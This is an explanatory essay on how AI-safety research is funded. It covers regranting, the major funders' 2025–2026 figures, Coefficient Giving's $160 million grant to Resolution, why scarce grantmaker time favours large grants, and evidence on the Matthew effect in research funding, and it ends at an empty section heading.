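# Regranting and the funding advantage of large AI-safety organisations over small ones

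## Who pays for AI safety work, and what regranting means

Regranting means giving money to a person or organisation that then chooses the final recipients. AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Regranting matters there because a few very wealthy donors supply most of the field's charitable money and cannot know most of the people who might use it well. A funder can have its own staff find researchers and assess their work, or it can give part of its budget to someone closer to the work and let that person decide.

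AI companies pay for safety research on their own systems, and several governments run AI safety institutes, but much of the independent work depends on philanthropy. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs the field's largest funder, said that infrastructure such as the Redwood Research laboratory "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Berger is not a neutral source, because his organisation funds Redwood.

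### How a grant travels from donor to recipient

Coefficient Giving is an example of the direct route. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away across all its causes. A grantmaker, someone a funder employs to find, assess and recommend grants, investigates a possible recipient. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient pays the recipient, which spends the money on expenses such as salaries and computing.

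Under regranting, the original donor gives up that final choice. Manifund, an online funding platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, gives individual experts, called regrantors, budgets to spend at their own discretion. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) compares them to "part-time program officers", the staff who make grants at a foundation. In August 2023 four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, put about $143,000 into Timaeus, a research project set up to study how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. An organisation can also be a regrantor. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its programme of grants for people changing careers, along with a supporting grant, to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now chooses the recipients.

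Many new projects have no legal body that can accept a charitable gift. Under fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives and administers the money on the project's behalf. This arrangement is common among small projects. When Timaeus announced its launch in October 2023, it named the charity Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, publishes the receiving charity beside each grant it recommends. Ashgro appears beside eight of the 88 grants in the list that SFF (2025) released, once with another charity. By then Timaeus had its own corporation to receive its money. Fiscal sponsorship alone does not count as regranting, because the sponsor takes legal charge of a grant but does not choose who gets it.

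The $143,000 was also a seed grant, a small first grant that lets a person or project start. Follow-on funding is the later, usually larger money that a project receives after a seed grant. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Timaeus received follow-on funding of $455,000 from SFF later in the autumn of 2023, then grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Much smaller seed grants can also lead to follow-on funding. Neel Nanda, a regrantor, gave $8,000 towards Gavin Leech's *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, a survey of the field. Chen then mentioned the project in a forum post, which led Coefficient Giving to pay for the rest, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*.

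It is tempting to credit a seed grant with everything that came after it. The better measure is its counterfactual effect, the difference the grant made compared with what would have happened without it. Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded Timaeus, told Manifund that the first grant meant the group "could start months earlier than we otherwise would have." On his account the grant bought some months of research, which is a good deal less than the whole later history of the organisation. (Manifund published the remark in a post arguing for regranting, and it raises money for regranting.)

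Hoogland (2026) reports that Timaeus later asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 for a second set of projects and received $80,680. The UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and SFF supplied the remaining funds. Timaeus did not try to complete all four projects it had proposed, partly because it lacked the full sum and partly because its priorities changed. If a donor had supplied the missing $589,000, part of it would probably have replaced money that came from elsewhere anyway, so the donation would have increased Timaeus's total funding by less than its full amount.

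### The main funders

The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as revised on 1 November 2026. Staff figures count full-time equivalents working on AI safety, and a dash means the bulletin gives no figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | 0 | $250M | 3 |
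| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to major donors) | $60M | – | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | – | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund, UK and Sweden) | – | – | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons (shared grant rounds, announced July 2026) | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (multi-donor fund for urgent gaps) | $15M | – | $40M | 1 |
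| Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation) | $10M | 27 | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | about 0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (backed by the German investor Jan Beckers) | – | – | $10M | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 |

The figures in the table add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. Both totals include some money twice, because one funder sometimes gives through another.

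There are also fewer independent donors than rows, and Moskovitz is the clearest example. He backs Coefficient Giving and is paying for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, and Lightcone Commons listed him for about $5 million of its first round.

In 2025 the mean grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, $390,000 at SFF (using its exact total of $34.33 million) and $41,000 at Manifund. Coefficient's mean grant was therefore more than forty times Manifund's. If anything, the gap is wider, because Manifund counts projects, and one project can receive several donations.

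However, grant sizes vary widely around each funder's mean. Coefficient's grants run from $12,000 to $160 million. Those in SFF's 2025 list run from $15,950 to $2.035 million, with a median of about $240,000. That is well below the mean, because eight grants of more than $1 million make up a third of the total. BlueDot's 1,181 rapid grants average about $3,000 each, while its 95 career transition grants average about $59,000.

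Coefficient Giving's grants are also getting bigger. In 2025, the larger of its two funds that Manifund tallies made 189 public grants with a mean of $1.7 million. The 75 grants listed for 2026 by the start of November had a mean of $3.2 million, and that list leaves out the largest grant. Coefficient Giving says it made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, its category for AI and biosecurity work, in 2026.

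Manifund calls these numbers "often best guesses based on public info". The 2025 column is the more reliable of the two, but its $409 million for Coefficient is a tally of grants in the two funds' public databases, while Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. The two totals cover different sets of grants, so one cannot be used to correct the other.

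The 2026 column mixes several kinds of evidence. Coefficient's $1 billion is based on its statement that it is on track to commit more than that, and on its recent pace of giving. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. SFF's $64 million is the result of a finished round, and is more than twice SFF's upper estimate of $28 million. Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. The figures for BlueDot and Manifund extend the year's giving so far to December.

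More money may be coming. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger reckoned that spending a tenth of that each year would come to around $40 billion. That money would be shared among all the causes the new donors care about, not just AI safety, and it depends on listings that were only planned when he spoke. Coefficient cites this prospect as one reason to build up organisations now, because they need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. It also says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its own growth.

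### Resolution and its $160 million

The grant missing from Coefficient's public database went to Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. One founder, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and brought colleagues from its alignment team. Another, Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics, came from Timaeus with Hoogland and others. Three years after four regrantors started it with $143,000, the Timaeus project became part of an organisation with a thousand times as much money.

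They launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Two weeks later they changed it because, as Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, they had discovered that a former colleague of the founders had started a software verification company called Sequent about a month before them. The grant was announced in the second week of July, and Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Berger calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet."

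At its launch, Resolution planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to raise $100–150 million initially, then at least ten times more if the early work succeeded. Its researchers intend to pursue several mathematical and experimental approaches at once and to automate much of the work with AI models, which requires a large computing budget. The founders argued that small nonprofits would struggle to do this.

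If paid in full, the grant will exceed the $100–150 million that the founders first set out to raise. Resolution says the grant consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for regranting. Coefficient Giving is initially the sole funder, and it confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. Counting back from the announcement, that conversation must have come before the public launch. Within its first couple of months, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, which carried a recruitment notice for it.

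For scale, $160 million is about ninety times Coefficient's mean grant in 2025. It is two and a half times the $63 million that SFF recommended across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, and about twenty times what Manifund expects to distribute in the whole year.

In its launch announcement, Resolution said it expected to raise such sums more easily as one large organisation than as a collection of small ones. It hoped that formal relationships with other organisations could reduce what it called the "large-org funding advantage". It also said it might try regranting in future, and would meanwhile make the case for smaller organisations to funders.

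Large organisations would receive more money than small ones even if funders judged every proposal perfectly, because they have more people to pay. The large-organisation funding advantage therefore means only the extra funding that an organisation attracts because of its size, beyond what the merit of its work would bring. A small organisation here is roughly one that has raised less than $1 million. Timaeus was small by this measure at the end of 2023, when it had raised about $600,000.

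Resolution's grant alone does not show whether such an advantage exists. Irving had helped develop one of the main techniques that AI companies use to train their models to behave well, so a funder might have backed him generously at any scale. Resolution was also still very small and barely a month old when it announced the money, so Coefficient was funding the size it planned to reach. A funder could reasonably do that if the research needs a large staff and a great deal of computing. If it does not, the same money might have achieved more across dozens of smaller groups. The questions are therefore why large organisations attract extra money, whether this harms the research, and, if it does, whether regranting or formal ties between organisations could offset it.

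## Why scarce grantmaker time favours large grants

Large organisations attract extra money partly because every grant takes up a funder's staff time, and a bigger grant takes only a little more. Assessing a $5 million proposal takes longer than assessing a $50,000 one, but nowhere near a hundred times longer. A funder with plenty of money and few grantmakers therefore has a reason to prefer large grants even when small ones would do as much good per dollar.

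The hours grow slowly with grant size because of the tasks involved. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by 80,000 Hours (a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker has to judge whether the idea makes sense, whether the applicants can carry it out, and whether to attach conditions. Applicants may present themselves too favourably, so the grantmaker also talks to people who have worked with them and to neutral experts. A call to a former colleague takes half an hour whether the applicant wants $50,000 or $5 million.

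Two recent decisions suggest that larger grants take less time per dollar. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Resolution's $160 million took six weeks, so sixteen times the money took three and a half times as long. However, calendar days are only a loose guide to staff hours, and both decisions were unusually quick.

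### The smallest grant worth assessing

A short formula captures the trade-off. Suppose a grant of s dollars needs h hours of assessment. Each dollar does an amount of good b, and would do an amount λ (lambda) in its next-best use, which might be another grant or simply a bank account until next year. An hour of the grantmaker's time, spent on other work, does an amount of good μ (mu). Making the grant then gains (b − λ)s, and assessing it costs μh. Gain and cost are equal at

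s* = μh / (b − λ)

and assessing any grant smaller than s* does less good than the grantmaker could have done with the same hours elsewhere.

The threshold rises when assessment is slow or when grantmakers have other valuable things to do. It falls when the grant is much better than the next-best use of the money. The threshold exists only because h does not grow in proportion to s. If a grant ten times larger took ten times as many hours to assess, size would not affect the comparison.

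Some illustrative numbers show how high the threshold can be. Coefficient expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, and the August edition of Manifund's funder bulletin put its AI safety staff at 70. That is about $14 million each, or about $7,900 for every hour of an 1,800-hour working year. (With the 75 staff in the November edition, it is about $7,400.)

If all grants do equal good per dollar, μ equals $7,900 × (b − λ), because an hour spent on other grants would move $7,900. Substituting this into the formula cancels (b − λ) and leaves s* = $7,900 × h. A 40-hour assessment is then worthwhile only for grants above about $317,000, and a $50,000 grant is worth making only if the grantmaker can assess it within about six hours.

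A small grant that takes 40 hours of a grantmaker's time is worth making only if each of its dollars adds about six times as much value over its next-best use as a dollar of an ordinary grant does. If unspent money does no good, the small grant must do about six times as much good per dollar as the ordinary one. If an unspent dollar does half as much good as a dollar in an ordinary grant, the required ratio falls to 3.7.

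The answer also depends on whose hours are counted. Of the 75 staff, only 43 work on Coefficient's AI-focused teams, according to Manifund's November edition, and the rest are a share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff. A new recruit might also move more money than the average staff member. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told potential applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The table shows the smallest grant worth assessing at three rates, using the low end of his range.

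| Hours of assessment | $7,900 an hour (all 70 staff) | $12,900 an hour (43 staff on AI teams) | $16,700 an hour (new hire moving $30M a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $48,000 | $78,000 | $100,000 |
| 40 | $317,000 | $517,000 | $667,000 |
| 100 | $794,000 | $1.3M | $1.7M |
| 300 | $2.4M | $3.9M | $5.0M |

Coefficient does not apply such a cut-off and has made grants as small as $12,000. The rates are also averages, whereas the formula uses the value of the next hour. If the funder has already made the best large grants, the next hour is worth less than the average one and the true threshold is lower. Still, a funder in this position would sometimes turn down a $50,000 project that is as good per dollar as the $5 million project it accepts. This gives large organisations a funding advantage in the strict sense, even if the funder makes no mistake.

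### First grants and renewals

Renewals are cheaper to assess than first grants. The grantmaker already knows the people and has seen what they did with the last grant. A newcomer needs checking from scratch and is more likely to be a disappointment, so the funder also has to count the hours it spends on newcomers it refuses. If one first-time assessment in four ends in a grant, a 40-hour assessment pays only above about $1.27 million at the rate of $7,900 an hour. A six-hour renewal that is certain to go through pays above $48,000. (The hours and the odds here are invented, but the direction is not in much doubt.)

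A Coefficient grantmaker who comments as "cb" wrote under lukeprog's post that staff make some renewals very quickly but spend longer on others, helping with plans, hires and strategy. Another commenter, Jay K, observed that a funder's legal risk and operating costs grow roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size, and that grants to individuals or to recipients overseas carry extra costs. Grants of these two kinds are often small.

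Once a funder knows a group well, it can grant a lot more money with little further checking by helping the group grow. Muehlhauser lists renewals as one of the three kinds of grant his colleagues make, with special attention to scaling up the best performers. Coefficient Giving gives two examples of grantees its staff encouraged to propose bigger plans. Redwood Research, which had received $36 million in November 2025, is to get more than $70 million over the next two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received over the previous four. Coefficient adds that it does not want every organisation to scale. Both groups may well deserve the money, but they would have an advantage even over an equally good unknown group, because checking that group would take more staff time.

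Grants for organisations that do not exist yet take the most staff time to produce. Coefficient's staff identify work that nobody is doing, sketch a project, look for a founder and help them start. Muehlhauser says this needs "far more staff capacity per dollar moved" than renewals or incoming proposals. If the search takes 300 hours, the table implies a grant of at least $2.4 million, unless the project is exceptionally good per dollar. A funder that creates organisations this way therefore has a reason to make them large from the start.

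### How few grantmakers there are

In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. The grantmaker spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Even 60 people would be few for the roughly $1.85 billion that the main funders expect to give this year.

The shortage has already closed one route to funding. Early in 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* was still open to individuals and organisations working on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Grants typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient had closed the call by May because, according to lukeprog's post, the team needed the time to search for founders of new organisations, though it would have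 preferred to do both. The closure affected small governance groups as a higher threshold would have, but it only partly fits the model, because Coefficient moved its staff to work that takes more hours per dollar. That makes sense if it expects the new organisations to be unusually valuable.

Muehlhauser also explains that the money a missing grantmaker would have granted usually sits in an account for another year. A delayed dollar still has some value, so the loss from one unfilled post is smaller than $30 million of forgone grants. The more urgent the work, the larger the loss. Coefficient thinks that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, in which case a year's delay would greatly reduce what the money could achieve.

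The concentration of Coefficient's largest grants in 2026 is consistent with grantmakers favouring large grants because their time is scarce. But a bigger budget and a growing field would also lead to bigger grants, so the pattern alone cannot show how much of the change is due to scarce staff time.

### The money expected from AI company listings

More money would put more pressure on the same staff. Alexander Berger's forecast to Smith of $40 billion a year depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Stan (2026) noted in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this was a modelled projection, not a commitment. She also pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on those companies' valuations.

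The Business Times' *US blockbuster IPOs are creating new millionaires* breaks down Nan Ransohoff's $370 billion estimate, on which the forecast rests. About $220 billion, nearly 60 percent of the total, is the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI. Another $90 billion comes from pledges by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and $60 billion comes from Anthropic's donation-matching scheme.

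Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share when it listed on 19 November 2026, and it was worth $1.27 trillion by the close, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The Anthropic part of the projection comes to about $17 billion a year if that figure replaces Ransohoff's $90 billion and a tenth of the assets is spent each year. OpenAI had not yet listed, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes it as under more pressure to move quickly.

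None of this money will reach small AI safety groups soon. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and AI safety will get only part of it. KSL also quotes Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

But even a small share would matter to the field, which had received less than $5 billion in philanthropy in total by mid-2026, according to 80,000 Hours' best guess. At its current pace, Coefficient would need about 70 more staff for every additional $1 billion a year. If the same 70 people had to move $2 billion instead, they would each have to move about $15,900 an hour, and the smallest grant worth a 40-hour assessment would rise from $317,000 to $635,000. More money without more grantmakers could therefore make it harder for small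 applicants to get grants, at least from the funder that receives the money.

### Are grantmakers really the limit?

The argument depends on grantmakers' time being scarce, which many readers of lukeprog's post doubted. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He has worked as a temporary assessor for SFF, whose assessors investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that either this process works and is easy, so Coefficient could do it too, or it is hard and SFF is doing harm.

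Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient, its next project may fall below Coefficient's bar, staff may have funded it recently and lack the time to look again every few months, or it may be waiting in the queue. Only the last two are problems of staff time, so a staff shortage explains only part of Alexander's puzzle. Muehlhauser also said that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas his team would probably put most of its new staff time into strategy and the search for founders. The shortage is therefore of people who can find a gap in the field and someone to fill it, and SFF's success with ready-made proposals is weak evidence of how hard that is.

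Coefficient often hires fewer grantmakers in a round than it planned, and Robi Rahman asked why it did not make an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that runners-up often fall below the bar, and that managers have little time to supervise weaker staff. Rahman replied that Coefficient should hire more managers. The recruitment figures also weakened Coefficient's case. In May it extended the deadline because too few people had applied, but a rejection email that a commenter quoted in June put the number of applications at over 1,500.

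Coefficient can receive many applications and still lack suitable candidates, but the volume does show that its hiring bar, not a lack of interest, limits the number of hires. Whether the bar is too high depends on how much damage a weaker grantmaker would do. Muehlhauser gave managers' time as one of several reasons for keeping the bar where it is, but did not name the others. That reason seems weak if each missing hire delays $30 million or more, particularly since he also said that generalists straight out of university had moved "tons of money" within 18 months. Peter Slattery, another commenter, suggested starting people on very small grants and giving bigger budgets to those who chose well.

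Marcus Abramovitch, one of the four regrantors who first funded Timaeus, questioned the numbers on different grounds. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full time on AI safety and about 50 of them were grantmakers, or one for every 28. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and never need a grant. Since organisations often have around ten staff, each grantmaker would need to handle only about three organisations. The Coefficient grantmaker "cb" thought 1,400 was too low, and that the right comparison was with everyone who could be working on AI safety if funded. Abramovitch was unconvinced, because on some views that group includes nearly everyone alive.

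Neither ratio settles the matter, since nobody in the exchange had a figure for what the ratio should be. Coefficient's workload is more informative. Manifund counted 232 Coefficient grants in 2025, about five for each of the 43 people now on Coefficient's AI teams. At 40 hours each, simple assessments of five grants would fill only about a ninth of a working year. Either the average grant takes far more than 40 hours, or most of the time goes on refusals, strategy, advice to grantees and the search for founders. The second explanation fits what Coefficient's staff say about their work. It also means that how busy they are depends partly on what Coefficient has decided a grantmaker should do.

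Founders may be even scarcer than grantmakers. In December 2025, Coefficient reported in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. Aaron Scher, commenting on lukeprog's post, argued that when money is plentiful and strong applicants are few, extra grantmakers have little to assess, and some existing ones should perhaps do the work themselves. He thought extra grantmakers were worth hiring only if grantmakers could reliably create new organisations, and he had seen no evidence that would justify confidence that they could.

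Muehlhauser had anticipated part of this in his post. He acknowledged that the supply of founders was another limit, but claimed that staff could find more founders by searching for longer, and that Coefficient had already built large new grantees with people from outside its own networks. The public evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. 80,000 Hours quotes Catherine Brewer, a Coefficient grantmaker, on two researchers who were leaving a major AI company with other job offers. She thinks the grant that launched their organisation would probably not have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly. Her account is plausible, but she works for the funder, and one success doesn't show how many searches fail.

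If Coefficient is right, an hour spent finding a founder is worth a lot, μ is high, and small proposals will keep losing out for defensible reasons. If the sceptics are right, its grantmakers could assess many more small proposals without giving up much other valuable work, so scarce time doesn't justify preferring large grants. The evidence suggests a shortage of people who can search for founders well, but it is much weaker for a shortage of people who could competently assess a $50,000 application.

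### What Coefficient has changed

Coefficient Giving's most direct response has been to shorten its investigations, which it says lets each grantmaker assess more grants and shortens the wait for applicants. In the formula, halving h halves the threshold only if μ stays the same. If staff cut every assessment from 40 hours to 20 and use the time saved to make more grants of the usual size, they move $15,900 per hour instead of $7,900, and the smallest grant worth assessing is still $317,000. Small applicants gain only when Coefficient starts to run out of good large grants, or when it cuts assessment time more for small grants than for others.

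Shorter investigations also lead to more mistakes. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted past grants, either because the research behind them was faulty or because the grant did harm, for example by paying for advocacy that provoked a political backlash. A quick check is easiest to defend for a small grant because less money is at risk, though a small grant can still do a lot of damage.

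Coefficient has also moved decisions closer to the grantmaker who knows the case. This particularly helps small grants, because a layer of review takes about as much time for a small grant as for a large one, so removing it saves more time per dollar granted. It also saves the time of senior staff, which Muehlhauser describes as especially scarce. However, Coefficient says it removed steps especially for grants "clearly above our bar", and a grantee with a long record meets that standard more easily than a newcomer. Giving a budget to someone outside the organisation would take the same approach further.

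In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, an open call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, to address the scarcity of founders. According to Coefficient's *Project Tailwind*, the team is also recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and arranging pitch days with other organisations. These measures shift some of the searching to people outside its grantmaking staff.

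The application process also takes little staff time. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a written proposal followed by a short pitch meeting, with especially strong candidates going straight to the meeting. Software discards submissions that are off topic or appear to be AI-generated, and Coefficient does not expect to answer everyone. That is hard on applicants, but it reduces the time staff spend on refusals, which is a large part of the time needed to consider newcomers. It may help an unknown founder more than any of the other changes, provided the software does not discard good proposals.

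Tailwind offers grants in three sizes: $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. At $7,900 an hour, even the smallest grant would justify about 25 hours of assessment, so the range suits a funder that is short of staff. Individuals can apply for the first stage without a legal entity. But Coefficient Giving advises founders to consider joining an existing organisation, partly because of returns to scale, and it invites proposals for new teams within existing organisations. A researcher who needs $50,000 for six months of work would have to look elsewhere, because that amount is well below Tailwind's minimum.

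## Why past grants, fixed costs and pay bring large organisations more money

Even a funder with all the grantmakers it wanted would probably give more money to large organisations than to small ones. Large organisations have usually won grants before, and later funders take that as a sign of quality. They can spread costs such as computer security over more projects, and they can offer salaries that attract well-known researchers. A grantmaker is also more likely to know someone who works at a large organisation.

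A large organisation deserves extra money if it produces more research per dollar. If it is merely easier to check, the funder saves effort but may miss better work elsewhere. An easier way to check other applicants would fix this. If the organisation gets money this year only because it got money last year, favouring it does not benefit research.

### Past grants as a sign of quality

Funders have to judge research before anyone has done it, so they look for clues, and an earlier grant is an easy one to find. It suggests that somebody competent examined the applicants and approved of them, so each grant helps an organisation win the next.

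FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names five principal supporters and calls their backing "a strong vote of confidence". That backing is better evidence for the next funder if the supporters judged independently. Suppose that half of all applicants deserve funding and that each funder judges correctly 70 percent of the time. If five funders independently approve the same applicant, the chance that it deserves the money is almost 99 percent. If one funder investigated and the other four followed its lead, the chance is only 70 percent, although the list of supporters is just as long. In a small field where funders talk to one another, most cases probably fall between these two.

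Sociologists call this kind of cumulative advantage the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have. Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drew on interviews in which Nobel laureates said that famous scientists get too much credit, both for joint papers and for discoveries that several people make independently. He believed the laureates because they were the ones who benefited. He also used the term "41st chair" for the position of people like Descartes, Molière and Rousseau, whom the French Academy never admitted because it has only 40 seats. Any honour with a fixed number of places also separates people of similar ability, and those who receive it often get better facilities, which help them do better work.

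Merton thought the effect was also useful, because a famous name on a paper could help a new idea find readers. He cited a finding that a typical chemist read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. However, interviews could not show how much of a scientist's success came from earlier success, because someone who wins two grants may be a better scientist than someone who wins none.

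Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) separated the two explanations in *The Matthew effect in science funding*. The main Dutch research funder scores applications for a €250,000 early-career grant and awards it to everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly identical scores, so who wins is close to chance. Any later gap between the two groups should therefore come from the grant itself.

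| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Excluding the first grant, the narrow winners had raised more than twice as much as the narrow losers after eight years, a difference of about €180,000. Their publications and citations showed no corresponding jump at the cut-off, so better research does not seem to explain their later success. But Bol and colleagues note that the first grant may have given winners time to write stronger proposals.

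Part of the gap arose because the losers stopped applying. Of those who did apply for a mid-career grant, about 25 percent of the narrow losers won one, against 44 percent of the narrow winners. If the winners had applied as often as they did but succeeded only at the losers' rate, about 15 percent of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 26 percent. On this reckoning, applying more often accounts for roughly a third of the gap. (The split is only approximate, because people who try again after a rejection may differ from people who try again after a win.)

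A larger replication by Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, found a weaker effect across 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Across all applicants, 26 percent of early winners later won another grant, against 15 percent of the rest. Near the cut-off, where the two groups were most alike, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier winners did not get better review scores. Their advantage came mostly from applying more often. For an applicant of average quality, the estimated chance of applying again within five years was 36 percent after a win and 29 percent after a rejection.

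Traag and colleagues could follow applicants only within a single funder, so their data don't distinguish rejected applicants who found money elsewhere from those who gave up. That could make the effect look larger than it is. Still, their results cast doubt on the idea that reviewers are overly impressed by past grants, at least where a panel scores each proposal.

It is also unclear how long the advantage lasts. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared narrow winners and losers at the US National Institutes of Health. The losers received $0.29 million less from the institutes over the next five years, but the difference had disappeared in the five years after that. In the Dutch data the gap was still growing after eight years. Early-career medical researchers in the UK who won a grant also went on to raise more research income, according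 to *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, with no overall difference in their other academic results. (Women who won did improve their citations more than women who did not.)

These studies mix the effects of prestige with those of money. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2012), Azoulay, Stuart and Wang isolated the effect of prestige by studying scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity. The post brings both status and a big budget, so to exclude the effect of the budget, they counted citations only to papers the scientists had published before their appointment. They paired 3,636 of these papers with others from the same journal and year that had similar citation records, by scientists who had won other early-career prizes but not this post.

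The appointment made little difference overall. It mainly helped papers from the year before, which gained about 24 more citations over ten years than comparison papers (68 on average). The boost was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and also larger for novel work and previously less prominent scientists. Matching only the scientists, not their papers, produced a bigger effect, but more than a third of it disappeared when Azoulay and colleagues compared papers from the same journal. Some of the apparent benefit of a famous name therefore comes from better work.

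The pattern is in citations rather than grants, but it suggests that reputation matters most when quality is hard to judge. The quality of alignment research is hard to judge because nobody can yet test most of it on the systems it is ultimately meant for.

### From scientists to organisations

*The Matthew Effect in Science* ends by suggesting that the same process, on a larger scale, concentrates scientific resources and talent. There is less evidence on organisations than on individuals. *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) studied British charities that applied for grants from lottery money. When applicants had the same formal score, the funder probably chose between them for reasons unrelated to quality, so the outcome was nearly random. Overall, the study found that a grant did not lead other donors to give less. Among smaller charities,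 a grant improved the chances of survival and brought in other income. The benefits could last several years, and may have been greater when the grant served as seed funding.

So the effect seems to exist for organisations, but it is strongest for small ones. That makes sense because a funder learns little from one more grant to an organisation that already has twenty, and it fits the finding about less prominent scientists. Timaeus's history fits too, although a strong group might have won its later grants anyway. Groups that have never had a grant lose the most. Spreading first grants more widely would help them more than limiting what established organisations receive.

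Germany's Excellence Initiative gave selected universities extra money. *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* reviews earlier research which found that the great majority of these universities already held leading or average positions before the funding began, and that very few universities with highly cited research later moved up or down the rankings.

The studies of scientists apply only imperfectly to AI safety organisations. A scientist who loses a grant competition usually has a university post and can try again next year, whereas a small nonprofit may close. Fewer rejected organisations may reapply, which would make the effect of past grants on later funding stronger than it is for scientists. On the other hand, a grantmaker considering a renewal can look closely at what the last grant produced, so a past grant may lead to better-informed decisions.

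*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* acknowledges that some cumulative advantage is to be expected if good researchers keep doing good work. Feedback can exaggerate the differences between researchers, though. A funder can distinguish good work from the effects of feedback fairly well by asking what the earlier money achieved. If it considers only who gave before, it copies those donors' mistakes along with their good choices.

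### Security, compute and fundraising

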